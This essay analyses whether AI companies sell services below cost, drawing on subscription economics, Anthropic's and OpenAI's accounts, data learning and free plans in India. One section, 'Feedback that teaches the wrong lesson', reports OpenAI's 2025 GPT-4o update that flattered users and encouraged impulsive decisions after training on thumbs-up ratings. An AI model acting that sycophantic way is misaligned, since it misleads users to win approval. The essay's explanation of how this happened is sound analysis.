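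One objection is that later investors would have to be foolish to buy. Wansley and Weinstein reply that even a small chance of a very large monopoly profit can justify a high price, and that these companies' failures look inevitable only in hindsight. The example supports this reply, because a buyer who pays 200 for a 10 per cent chance of 2,000 breaks even on average. If the true chance is only 2 per cent, the early investors still make the same profit, but the later ones lose 160 on average.

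Another objection is that start-ups set low prices to attract users, without intending to exclude anyone. Wansley and Weinstein accept that this is often true, but argue that the three companies kept their prices low for a long time and aimed them at particular rivals. WeWork, for instance, opened offices next to competitors and offered their members very cheap deals, which is useful evidence of predation. The length of the losses is weaker evidence, as the TriStar shows. The case against Bird is also weaker, because even a company with no rivals might put out many scooters so that customers could easily find one. Several other companies entered the market while Bird was losing money, much as McGee would have predicted.

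A rich individual could fund the same strategy, but venture capitalists are unusually well suited to it because they rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures.

Wansley and Weinstein would prefer to abolish the recoupment requirement. If it stays, they would let a claimant meet it by proving that investors bought shares because they expected recoupment. But investors also buy shares in companies whose losses are an investment in learning, so this proof would help to identify predation only if it showed where investors expected the profits to come from.

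### Applying the tests to AI plans

Suppose a flat-rate AI subscription costs 20 a month, and the average subscriber uses computing that costs 12. Each subscriber's share of the cost of developing the model is 15. The price is above average variable cost (12) but below average total cost (27). It would pass a US test based on average variable cost. In Europe, it could still be unlawful if the company was dominant and the price was part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

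The $200 ChatGPT plan may lose money on its heaviest users and still pass a cost test, because the test averages over all subscribers. The $14,000 estimate for full use of the plan therefore doesn't show that it fails. The estimate is also based on OpenAI's published price, which may be well above what the computing costs the company.

Recoupment would be hard to prove if customers can easily switch to another AI model. Sweeting lists features of real markets that make predation harder to sustain than in a two-firm economic model, including more than two firms, successive generations of a product and customers who think ahead. An AI company that drove out one rival would still face the others, and its lead might end with the next generation of models. Business customers can also split their spending to keep several suppliers going, although individual subscribers have little reason to do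 so.

The company's own forecasts would be the best evidence of its motive. Suppose it loses money on each subscriber. If it expects to recover these losses through cheaper computing, with every rival still in the market, the price is an investment. The price is predatory by Cabral and Riordan's definition if the company expects to recover them only if competitors run out of money.

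## Whether AI services are sold below cost

AI companies supply much the same computing on very different terms. Software developers pay a metered price for each request, subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and most users pay nothing. The companies also pay to train new models, and no single request causes that cost.

Whether AI services are sold below cost depends on what is measured. Metered access to the leading models seems to sell for well above the cost of serving it. Free use brings in only a little advertising money. A subscription can sell for more or less than it costs to serve, depending on how heavily the subscriber uses it. OpenAI as a whole spends about twice what it earns, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, roughly breaks even.

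### Metered access

Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. They pay by the token, a chunk of text about three or four characters long. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and its computing cost is the closest thing in this business to marginal cost.

Anthropic charges five times as much for text that its Opus model writes as for text that it reads, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). The gap reflects a difference in cost, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. If reading a million tokens costs $5 and writing a million costs $25, a customer who uses a million tokens pays $7 when nine tenths of them are read and $15 when half are. A single "price per token" is therefore weak evidence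 of whether a seller covers its costs.

The technology analyst Evans (2026) considers it clear that inference has a positive gross margin, meaning that revenue exceeds the direct cost of serving customers. The highest reported margin is Anthropic's, which Palazzolo put at 85 per cent in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, after the company published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. SemiAnalysis gives the same figure for inference, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At that margin, Anthropic spends $15 on answering requests for every $100 it takes in.

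The $15 leaves out the computing that trains new models, the pay of the people who design them, and the cost of selling them. It is also an average, so some customers could cost more to serve than they pay.

PitchBook says the cheapest API prices on the market are below the cost of serving requests, with lenders covering the gap. Anthropic could still have a large margin, because a company with the model that developers most want can charge far more than its costs while a weaker rival sells at a loss to attract them. A low price alone doesn't prove that a service is sold below cost, since smaller models also cost less to run.

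### What full use of a $200 plan costs

SemiAnalysis measured how much use AI subscriptions allow by running long coding tasks on each plan until it reached the weekly limits, then valued that use at API list prices. In June 2026, full use of a $200 monthly plan came to about $8,000 for Claude and $14,000 for ChatGPT.

These are retail values. If a café sells unlimited coffee for $20 and a customer drinks $30 worth at menu prices, the café still makes money as long as the coffee cost it less than $20.

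SemiAnalysis's own view of the cost is hidden in another of its figures. Utilisation is the share of a plan's usage limit that a customer consumes. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis calculated that Anthropic breaks even on its $200 plan at a utilisation of about 10 per cent, and OpenAI at 5.7 per cent. At break-even, the computing a customer uses costs exactly what the customer pays, so:

**cost of full use = monthly price ÷ break-even utilisation**

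This is 200 ÷ 0.10, or $2,000, for Claude and 200 ÷ 0.057, or about $3,500, for ChatGPT. Both are a quarter of the list-price value. Two companies with different models and chips would be unlikely to have exactly the same ratio, so SemiAnalysis probably assumed a margin of 75 per cent on list prices for both. The break-even points are only as reliable as that assumption, and the table shows how they change with it.

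| Inference cost as a share of list price | Cost of full use, Claude | Break-even utilisation | Cost of full use, ChatGPT | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 | 5% | $7,000 | 2.9% |
| 25% | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| 15% | $1,200 | 16.7% | $2,100 | 9.5% |

In every row of the table, a customer who used the whole limit would cost several times the monthly fee. For such a customer to be profitable, inference would have to cost less than 2.5 per cent of list price at Anthropic and 1.4 per cent at OpenAI, which is hard to believe. It is therefore safe to say that AI companies sell to their heaviest subscribers below cost, though $14,000 greatly overstates the loss.

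The dollar values also depend on how the customer uses the plan. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis explain in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* that a plan works like a monthly allowance of credits. Each model and type of token uses credits at its own rate, and these rates don't match the API prices, so the same $200 plan is worth more at list prices for some work than for other work. The values can change within months. ChatGPT's plan had the higher value in June, but by October Megalaa and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's plans were worth more than five times as much.

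### How light users change the average

Suppose 100 people subscribe to the $200 Claude plan, and a subscriber who uses the full limit costs Anthropic $2,000. Ninety of them use 5 per cent of the limit and cost $100 each. The other ten use half of it and cost $1,000 each. The company takes in $20,000 and spends $19,000, so the plan makes money although one subscriber in ten costs five times what they pay.

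Each heavy user loses the company $800 and each light user earns it $100, so it takes eight light users to offset one heavy one. If five of the light users become heavy ones, the company's costs rise to $23,500 and the plan loses $3,500. TechSpot reports that agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps on their own, can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary question. A subscriber who starts leaving an agent to work overnight may therefore become a heavy user within a day, without typing more.

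The most expensive plans probably have few light users, because light users have cheaper options. OpenAI used to advertise its $100 plan as having five times the usage of its $20 plan, and its $200 plan as having 20 times. The top plan therefore gave twice as much use per dollar as either of the others, which explains why its break-even utilisation, at 5.7 per cent, was half of theirs, at 11.4 per cent. (OpenAI has since halved the top plan's usage.)

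Under the June limits, anyone who needed no more than a quarter of the $200 plan's allowance could have bought the $100 plan. A subscriber who used a quarter of that allowance would have cost OpenAI about $875, so if everyone had bought the cheapest plan that met their needs, OpenAI would have lost money on every customer of the $200 plan. In practice, some customers buy a large allowance for one busy week and hardly use it the next, and others want a feature that only the $200 plan has. Even so, average use of the $200 plan was probably well above the average for a representative sample of ChatGPT users.

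Few people buy the $200 plan, however. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers bring in about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, so consumers paid about $5 billion, or at most $17 a month per paying user. Most of them must be on plans that cost $20 or less. OpenAI could lose heavily on the $200 plan and still make money on subscriptions overall if most $20 customers ask a few questions a day and use less than 11.4 per cent of their allowance.

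### Subscribers' share of the computing

Megalaa and colleagues roughly estimate that subscriptions make up 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and "can take up over 40% of inference compute". Inference compute is the computing used to answer requests and excludes training, so the estimate doesn't mean that subscribers account for 40 per cent of Anthropic's total spending.

On those figures, other customers provide 90 per cent of the revenue and use 60 per cent of the inference. Subscribers therefore pay a sixth as much as other customers for the same amount of computing.

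Even with that very large discount, Anthropic may not be selling subscriptions at a loss. Suppose it takes in $100 and spends $15 on inference, a gross margin of 85 per cent. Subscribers pay $10 and use 40 per cent of the computing, which costs $6. Other customers pay $90 and use the remaining $9 worth. Subscriptions then have a gross margin of 40 per cent. With the same shares of revenue and computing, they would break even at an overall margin of 75 per cent and lose money below that.

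Both inputs are uncertain. SemiAnalysis doesn't claim that its figure for subscriptions' share of revenue is precise, and the prospectus is consistent with a higher one. Anthropic billed 80 per cent of its first-half revenue by usage, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交S-1计划纳斯达克上市 冲刺美股首家基础大模型上市公司* (2026). Subscriptions could therefore account for as much as 20 per cent, in which case subscribers would pay $20 for their $6 of computing.

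The discount costs Anthropic more when computing is scarce. In the example, subscribers pay $10 for computing that costs Anthropic $6 and would bring in $60 at the price other customers pay. Anthropic gives up that $60 only if it lacks the capacity to serve both subscribers and the customers willing to pay the higher price. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's revenue by about $36 million for each megawatt of computing capacity.

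Megalaa and colleagues still think cheap plans can make sense as a way to win customers. They attribute a surge in the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, partly to the goodwill OpenAI earned by often resetting subscribers' usage limits early, which lets them do more work for the same fee. Winning customers this way adds to the future value of a sale, and what the companies learn from the extra use may add more.

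Falling costs could also make a loss-making plan profitable at the same price. According to *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (科技刀哥, 2026), SemiAnalysis expected in June that companies would eventually be able to sell the abilities of Claude Opus 4.8, then a fairly advanced model, at a profit for about $20 a month. It did not expect this for the newest models, which would stay expensive to run. Subscribers tend to want the newest models, so the plans may keep losing money on heavy users even as older models become cheaper.

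### Free use

A free user pays less than marginal cost by definition, so whether the company loses money on that user depends on what else the user brings in, such as advertising revenue.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it was on course to earn $1 billion a year from them (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By October it had 100,000 advertisers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*).

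Advertising brings in little per person. ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users by June, according to a TechSpot headline, and roughly 900 million of them pay nothing. If all the advertising revenue came from these people, each would bring in about $1.10 a year, or 9 cents a month. That would cover the cost of answering 30 questions a month only if each answer cost no more than 0.3 cents.

Advertising may cover the cost of some answers. If a small model costs $2 to write a million tokens, an answer of 500 tokens costs 0.1 cents, which advertising would cover three times over. It would not cover an answer of 5,000 tokens, which would cost 1 cent. OpenAI therefore probably loses money on free use at present, but a company can limit that loss by giving free users a small model and short answers. A company that subsidises cinema tickets or taxi rides can't reduce the cost of each one in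 this way.

Free users may also start paying. If enough do, the company can recover what it loses on the rest, like the niche-market seller that served 100 people at a loss to find the 20 who would pay more later.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first real view of the company's finances. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. The company made an operating profit of $974 million, or 8 per cent of revenue, and *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that this is after paying to train new models.

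The 85 per cent margin is the share of revenue left after paying for inference, the computing used to answer customers' requests, while the 8 per cent profit is the share left after other costs as well. If the 85 per cent margin held in the second quarter, inference cost about $1.7 billion, leaving $9.8 billion. Training, research and other computing would then have cost $3.9 billion, more than twice as much as inference. Staff, sales and everything else cost another $5.0 billion.

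A later version of the prospectus added the third quarter. The table uses figures from it as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures are the totals minus the later quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | All computing, $ billion | Revenue per $1 of computing | Operating profit or loss, $ billion |
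|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | 1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | −0.6 |

In early 2025, according to Lorica, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar of computing. Dividing its total costs by the number of requests would have suggested that it sold each answer for less than half of its cost. Revenue per dollar of computing then rose fivefold in just over a year, probably mainly because inference became cheaper and the cost of training was spread over many more sales. Prices did not drive the rise, since Anthropic was cutting some of them.

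Anthropic's return to a loss in the third quarter is also weak evidence about whether its prices cover its costs. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost much more than computing ordered years ahead, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted margin of 15 per cent, which also excludes pay in shares.

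Anthropic's prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this loss has little to do with the price of AI. The company had raised money with notes that investors can exchange for shares. When its value rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, the shares it owed them became worth far more. Under accounting rules, that increase counts as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. In the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

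### OpenAI's loss

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*), so the full operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

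Much of the $2.09 that OpenAI spends for each dollar of revenue, including the cost of training, doesn't rise with each answer, so supplying a dollar's worth of answers adds less than $2.09 to its costs. OpenAI may therefore resemble the firm that spent 12 on tooling, which sold three units for more than their marginal cost and still made a loss. At the same price and costs, that firm would have broken even with a fourth sale.

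The newsletter article *The Margin* reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40 per cent in 2024 to about 33 per cent in early 2026. If it was still 33 per cent in the third quarter, OpenAI spent $6.7 billion of its $10 billion in revenue on serving customers. That left $3.3 billion to cover $14.2 billion of other costs, which produced the loss of $10.9 billion. On these figures, OpenAI charges more on average than it spends on serving customers, though its margin is much smaller than Anthropic's.

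The two companies' margins differ partly because they count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. Suppose a customer pays 100 through a partner that keeps 20, and the request costs 30 to serve. The AI company keeps 50 under either method, but inference is 30 per cent of revenue under Anthropic's and 37.5 per cent under OpenAI's. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap between 85 and 33 per cent. OpenAI's many free users, who add costs but no revenue, probably explain more of it, provided that OpenAI includes them in its cost of serving customers.

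### Whether training belongs in the cost

The tooling comparison makes AI companies' finances look better than they are, because a firm can use the same tools for years, while customers abandon an AI model within months. Lorica reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September. A company that stopped training would save money for a quarter or two and then lose most of its sales. Over any longer period, training is a cost of staying in business that prices have to cover.

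Anthropic's prices in 2026 are close to its long-run average incremental cost, which includes development, while OpenAI's are far below its own. But a fast-growing company's accounts exaggerate the shortfall, because they set the cost of training the next model against the revenue from the last one. Suppose each model costs three times as much to train as the one before, and in the following year earns twice its training cost after paying for inference. A company that spent 3 on last year's model earns 6 from it this year and spends 9 on the next, so it reports a loss of 3. Next year it earns 18, spends 27 and reports a loss of 9, so its losses keep growing even though each model earns twice what it cost to train.

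This year's accounts would show the same loss even if the next model went on to cost 9 and earn only 6, so nobody can tell from them whether it will make money. OpenAI's loss is therefore good evidence that it is betting on much higher sales, but weak evidence that it charges too little for an answer today.

### What one more answer costs

Inference margins reflect the average cost of an answer, whereas the pricing rule uses the cost of one more. These costs can differ greatly for an AI company, because the cost of an extra answer depends on whether there are idle machines to produce it.

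Anthropic evidently had little spare capacity in the third quarter of 2026, since about half of its computing bill went on capacity it had rented at short notice. If this capacity cost twice as much per unit as long-term capacity, the average unit would cost 1.34 times as much as a long-term unit, while an additional unit would cost twice as much. A subscription plan that seemed to cover its costs at the average rate could then lose money on each new subscriber.

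When a firm has spare capacity, by contrast, an extra answer costs it almost nothing. By Tully's count, Anthropic had signed contracts for $630 billion of computing when it first published its prospectus, and it must pay for 70 per cent of that whether or not it uses it. Its customers have not made similar commitments, and many of the large ones can cut their spending at short notice. If demand fell short, Anthropic would have idle machines that it had to pay for anyway. It could then sell answers for a fraction of today's price, still charge more than marginal cost, and lose billions of dollars a year.

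## What AI companies learn from subsidised use, and who benefits

When an AI company sells cheaply, it gets a record of what people ask for and how they react to the answers. Some companies value that record enough to give away access in exchange for it. Google lets software developers use its Gemini models free up to a limit, and its terms allow it to use what they send to improve its products. It doesn't use paying developers' requests this way. OpenAI has given free daily tokens to developers who agree to share their requests.

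If the record leads to a better product or lower costs, the later profit is part of the future value of a below-cost sale. How large a subsidy that profit can justify depends on how much the company still has to learn and how much of what it learns also reaches its rivals.

### What requests reveal

Companies can learn from users' requests which tasks people bring to AI. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations with ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users. Many people wanted everyday help, such as information or practical guidance, and about 4 per cent of messages concerned programming. An Anthropic study published in February 2025 classified 37 per cent of Claude conversations as computing tasks.

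Two weeks after that study, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By November, six months after its full launch, it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Claude Code began as an employee's experiment and spread among Anthropic's own engineers, so the timing doesn't show that the study led to it. There is better evidence that customer use led to Cowork, a version for people who don't write code, which Anthropic released in January 2026. Anthropic said it was prompted to build Cowork when customers started using Claude Code for work other than programming.

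Companies also learn from use what people will pay for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. In late 2025, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens of input text for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. These prices don't measure how much each task is worth. A lawyer, for example, may pay little because a cheap model is good enough.

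In August 2025 OpenAI tested a price in India by introducing ChatGPT Go there for ₹399 (less than $5) a month. The plan had higher limits than the free one. OpenAI said it would learn from feedback before offering the plan elsewhere, and it extended the plan worldwide in January 2026.

People who use a model for real work also find its faults. The coding tool Cursor suggests the next change to a program, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025, Cursor reported that training on these reactions had produced a model that made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If programmers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and would see about 21 fewer suggestions they didn't want.

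Finally, a company can learn to serve requests more cheaply. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, so a company can process that text once and store the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that stored results covered 56 per cent of the text sent to its models in a day. It also found that demand fell at night. During those hours it moved machines from answering requests to research and training, and it introduced a night-time discount.

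### How use improves the product

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms that improve their products by learning from customer data. A better product attracts more use, which produces more data and improves the product further. Learning by doing, as in Lockheed's factory, lowers unit costs, but Hagiu and Wright point out in a 2020 version of the paper that data-enabled learning raises what customers will pay and can improve a product while they are still using it.

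Companies can learn across users or within one user's history. Correcting a common mistake in tax questions benefits every customer, while learning how one customer likes her letters written benefits only her. If that is worth $3 a month to her, a rival that knows nothing about her would have to charge $3 a month less to win her over, so what the assistant has learned works like a switching cost.

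Learning across users has diminishing returns. Suppose a service has 1 million customers, and each tenfold increase in the number of conversations it has learned from makes the service worth $1 more to each customer. If the company can charge for the whole improvement, each tenfold increase brings in $1 million.

| Conversations learned from | Average gain per conversation if the company keeps it all | If it keeps a third |
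|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 111 | 37 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 3.70 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.11 | 0.04 |

If the company loses 0.50 on each conversation, the data justify the loss up to about 1 million conversations. If rivals get two thirds of the benefit, that limit falls to about 100,000. A service as large as ChatGPT has millions of conversations every day, so the data from one more ordinary chat are probably worth almost nothing. Data can still justify a subsidy for a new product, a rare task or a language in which the model performs badly.

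Data also lose value with age. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) measured how quickly old posts on the discussion site Reddit became less useful for predicting new ones, and found that the rate varied by topic. When data lose value quickly, a steady supply of new data is worth more than a large stock of old data, so a company has a reason to keep subsidising use after launch, as Lockheed had a reason to keep building planes. A record of an AI model's mistakes, for example, may be of little use once a new model makes different ones.

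*Competing Bandits* (2020) argues that diminishing returns matter less when firms compete. Suppose one service answers 91 per cent of questions correctly and another answers 90. A firm with no competitors would gain little from the extra point, but if users can choose between the two services and all pick the better one, it gets all the users and all the new data.

So far, the AI market hasn't worked this way. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually held its position for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, even though OpenAI had far more consumer conversations to learn from. (OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so they understate OpenAI's sales.) *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) had already described the advantage from user data as minor compared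 with economies of scale in supplying AI. Hagiu and Wright's policy article *Data-enabled learning* also argues that learning from user data usually ties customers in less than ordinary network effects do.

### How much user data improve a model

Few studies have measured the effect. The best-known result for language models is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. They took requests that customers had typed into a test page, paid contractors to write and rank answers, and trained versions of GPT-3 on the results. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

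This is a very large gain from only tens of thousands of requests, which fits the steep early part of the curve. But it doesn't show how much the customers contributed. Contractors wrote some of the requests and ranked all of the answers, and OpenAI might have done nearly as well using only requests that contractors made up.

Cursor's result better isolates the effect of user reactions. But programmers sometimes accept bad code, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were more often correct. Search engines provide evidence from a later stage of learning from users. Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to try Bing, also used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much Bing's results would improve with more data. They concluded that sharing Google's search and click records with Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market share.

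Together, these results suggest that user data helps most when a company has little of it and users' reactions are quick and clear. None of them measures how much another million ordinary chats would improve one of today's leading models.

### Free plans in India

India has had the largest free offers of paid AI plans. Airtel (2025), a telecoms company, announced a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service, for all its customers. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users*, 2025). Google gave its AI Pro plan to customers of Airtel's rival Jio, according to Analytics India Magazine.

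| Plan | Free period | Who could get it | Usual price | First free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | 12 months | Airtel's 360 million customers, from July 2025 | ₹17,000 a year | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | 12 months | Anyone in India who signed up during the offer, from 4 November 2025 | ₹399 a month | November 2026 |
| Google AI Pro | 18 months | Jio customers with unlimited 5G, starting with those aged 18 to 25 | ₹19,500 a year | Spring 2027 |

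The companies gave up little revenue by charging nothing, so the main cost of the offers was computing. Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race?* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Indians had spent only $8 million on ChatGPT subscriptions since 2023. Yet poweredbyai.app's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* reports that India had about 19 per cent of the users of leading AI assistant apps in 2025, almost twice the American share.

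OpenAI said its aim was to help more people in India use advanced AI. Sneha Pandey, an analyst at Sensor Tower, thought the companies were betting that early users would stay once the free periods ended. The writer Nikhil Pahwa said in a report published by Scroll.in that the Airtel deal would help Perplexity compete with better-known services and raise money, and noted that Perplexity's valuation had risen after the offer. The commentator Bordoloi describes India as a place to gather data and test models. This is plausible, especially for Indian languages, but it is an outsider's view of the companies' motives.

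Perplexity's results are the furthest along. It began asking users for a payment card, and an analyst quoted in Business Today's *From free for a year to card on file* (2026) saw this as a way to identify those willing to pay. By August 2026, downloads had plunged, but use was holding up and revenue was rising, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026).

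This is a good sign for Perplexity, but rising revenue doesn't show that it will recover the cost of the free year. It also doesn't show that every paying customer values the service, because the accounts don't distinguish satisfied customers from those who have forgotten about a card on file. Many of the people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to make Bing their default kept it out of forgetfulness or laziness.

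The same problem affects ChatGPT Go, which renews at ₹399 a month unless the customer cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). The first free years ended only in November 2026, so it is too early to know how many people will keep paying. Suppose each user costs ₹50 a month to serve. A free year for 100 people then costs ₹60,000, and each person who later pays brings in ₹349 a month after costs. OpenAI would need about 17 months to recover the money if ten people pay, or about 34 months if five do.

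OpenAI has other ways to earn something from these users. In August 2026, it announced advertisements for the Free and Go plans in India (Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). It also reportedly offered three months at ₹99 a month to some customers who tried to cancel. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that the offer could appear after customers complained about the price and named Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI learns from the response whether a customer who refuses ₹399 will pay ₹99. But once newspapers describe the offer, people who would have paid the full price can give the same answers to get the discount, which makes those answers a worse guide to demand.

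Renewals in 2026 measure what people will pay for ChatGPT while its rivals give similar products away. Many Indians can still get Google's plan free until 2027, and Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* notes that Meta AI is free inside WhatsApp. So even a low renewal rate wouldn't show that Indians place little value on ChatGPT.

### Demand that depends on a low price

Heavy use at a low price can mislead a company about what people would buy at a price that covers the cost. Businesses' spending on AI in 2026 shows that this can happen even when someone pays the full metered price. Employers paid for the tokens, so they were free to the employees who used them. In the spring, some companies tracked how many tokens their employees used, and heavy use became a mark of status known as "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should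 use $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

The retreat began within months, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May, and other companies began steering employees towards cheaper models. Data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, show that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by September. In August, the top-spending 1 per cent of firms cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent.

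The average price fell partly because companies cut prices, as OpenAI did by 80 per cent for one of its cheaper models, and partly because customers chose cheaper models. If half of all tokens cost $1.50 per million and half cost $0.50, the average is $1. If the share of expensive tokens drops to 40 per cent, the average falls to $0.90 even though no price has changed.

The retreat was also limited. The heaviest spenders still paid about $7,200 per employee a month after managers started watching the bill. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she would like to charge businesses for completed work instead of tokens. Nobody gains status from paying for work they don't need, so this pricing would give OpenAI better evidence of what its customers value.

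Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly demand responds to price by comparing companies that sold a nearly identical product. Each ran the same open model, meaning one whose creator lets others run it. A 1 per cent higher price was associated with about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens sold. This figure doesn't reflect customers' choices alone, because OpenRouter's software often picks the supplier and favours cheap ones. Some customers also switched to another supplier of the same model. Demand across the whole market should therefore respond less to price in the short run, although the response may grow as businesses find new uses for AI.

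Suppose a company that sells at a quarter of its cost raises its price to cover the full cost. If demand responds as strongly as in this estimate, use drops to 21 per cent of its former level and revenue falls by 14 per cent. If use falls by only 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, use halves and revenue doubles. These are rough illustrations, because a fourfold increase is far outside the price differences in the data. But they show why a company can't tell from heavy subsidised use whether it has found a profitable market.

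### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

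Suppose that among users who ask an AI model about a weak business plan, 70% give a thumbs-up to praise and 50% give one to honest criticism. A company that trains its model on these ratings will teach it to praise weak plans. Collecting more ratings won't help, because a million will show the same preference as a thousand, only with more certainty. The useful evidence arrives months later, when the business fails, and the user doesn't go back to change the rating.

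A subsidy can make this worse if it attracts people whose tastes differ from those of later paying customers. The problem is smaller in programming, because a program that doesn't run gives quick evidence of a mistake. This may be one reason coding agents improved so fast.

OpenAI did learn from the episode. It said people had come to use ChatGPT for personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that it would pay more attention to this use in its safety work. Because OpenAI published the explanation, its rivals could learn the same lesson without repeating the mistake.

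### Which lessons rivals get

Published usage studies are public goods, so any company can learn from OpenAI's study what ChatGPT's users mostly want. OpenRouter's public rankings serve a similar purpose. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter gives developers a 1 per cent discount for letting it count their requests, which is a small subsidy for producing public information.

Rivals can also see which products succeed. After Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April. Google followed in June with Gemini CLI, which allowed up to 1,000 free requests a day. OpenAI and Google didn't have to discover that programmers wanted such a tool, but they still had to build one that worked well.

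A rival can go further and train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to train a small model, Alpaca, that behaved much like OpenAI's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that such copies picked up the original's style better than its knowledge. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged copying on a much larger scale when it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

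Distillation is an unusual spillover because the seller may subsidise a rival's copying and then lose customers to that rival. The rival collects answers through a subsidised plan for less than they cost to produce, then uses them to train a competing model. AI companies forbid this in their terms and can limit how much each account uses, but a limit low enough to stop copying would also frustrate honest heavy users.

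AI companies keep users' conversations private, along with most of what they learn from them about a model's failures and what an assistant has learned about a particular customer. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms using AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud service relied on a single model in a given month. Most of the others sent over 90 per cent of their requests to one model. These firms' main suppliers therefore see nearly all of their use, and rival suppliers see very little.

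A company has little reason to lose money finding out that people want a coding agent if rivals can copy the idea within months. It has more reason to subsidise use from which it learns about individual customers, or how to serve its own models more cheaply. Rivals can also learn its serving methods if it publishes them, as DeepSeek did.

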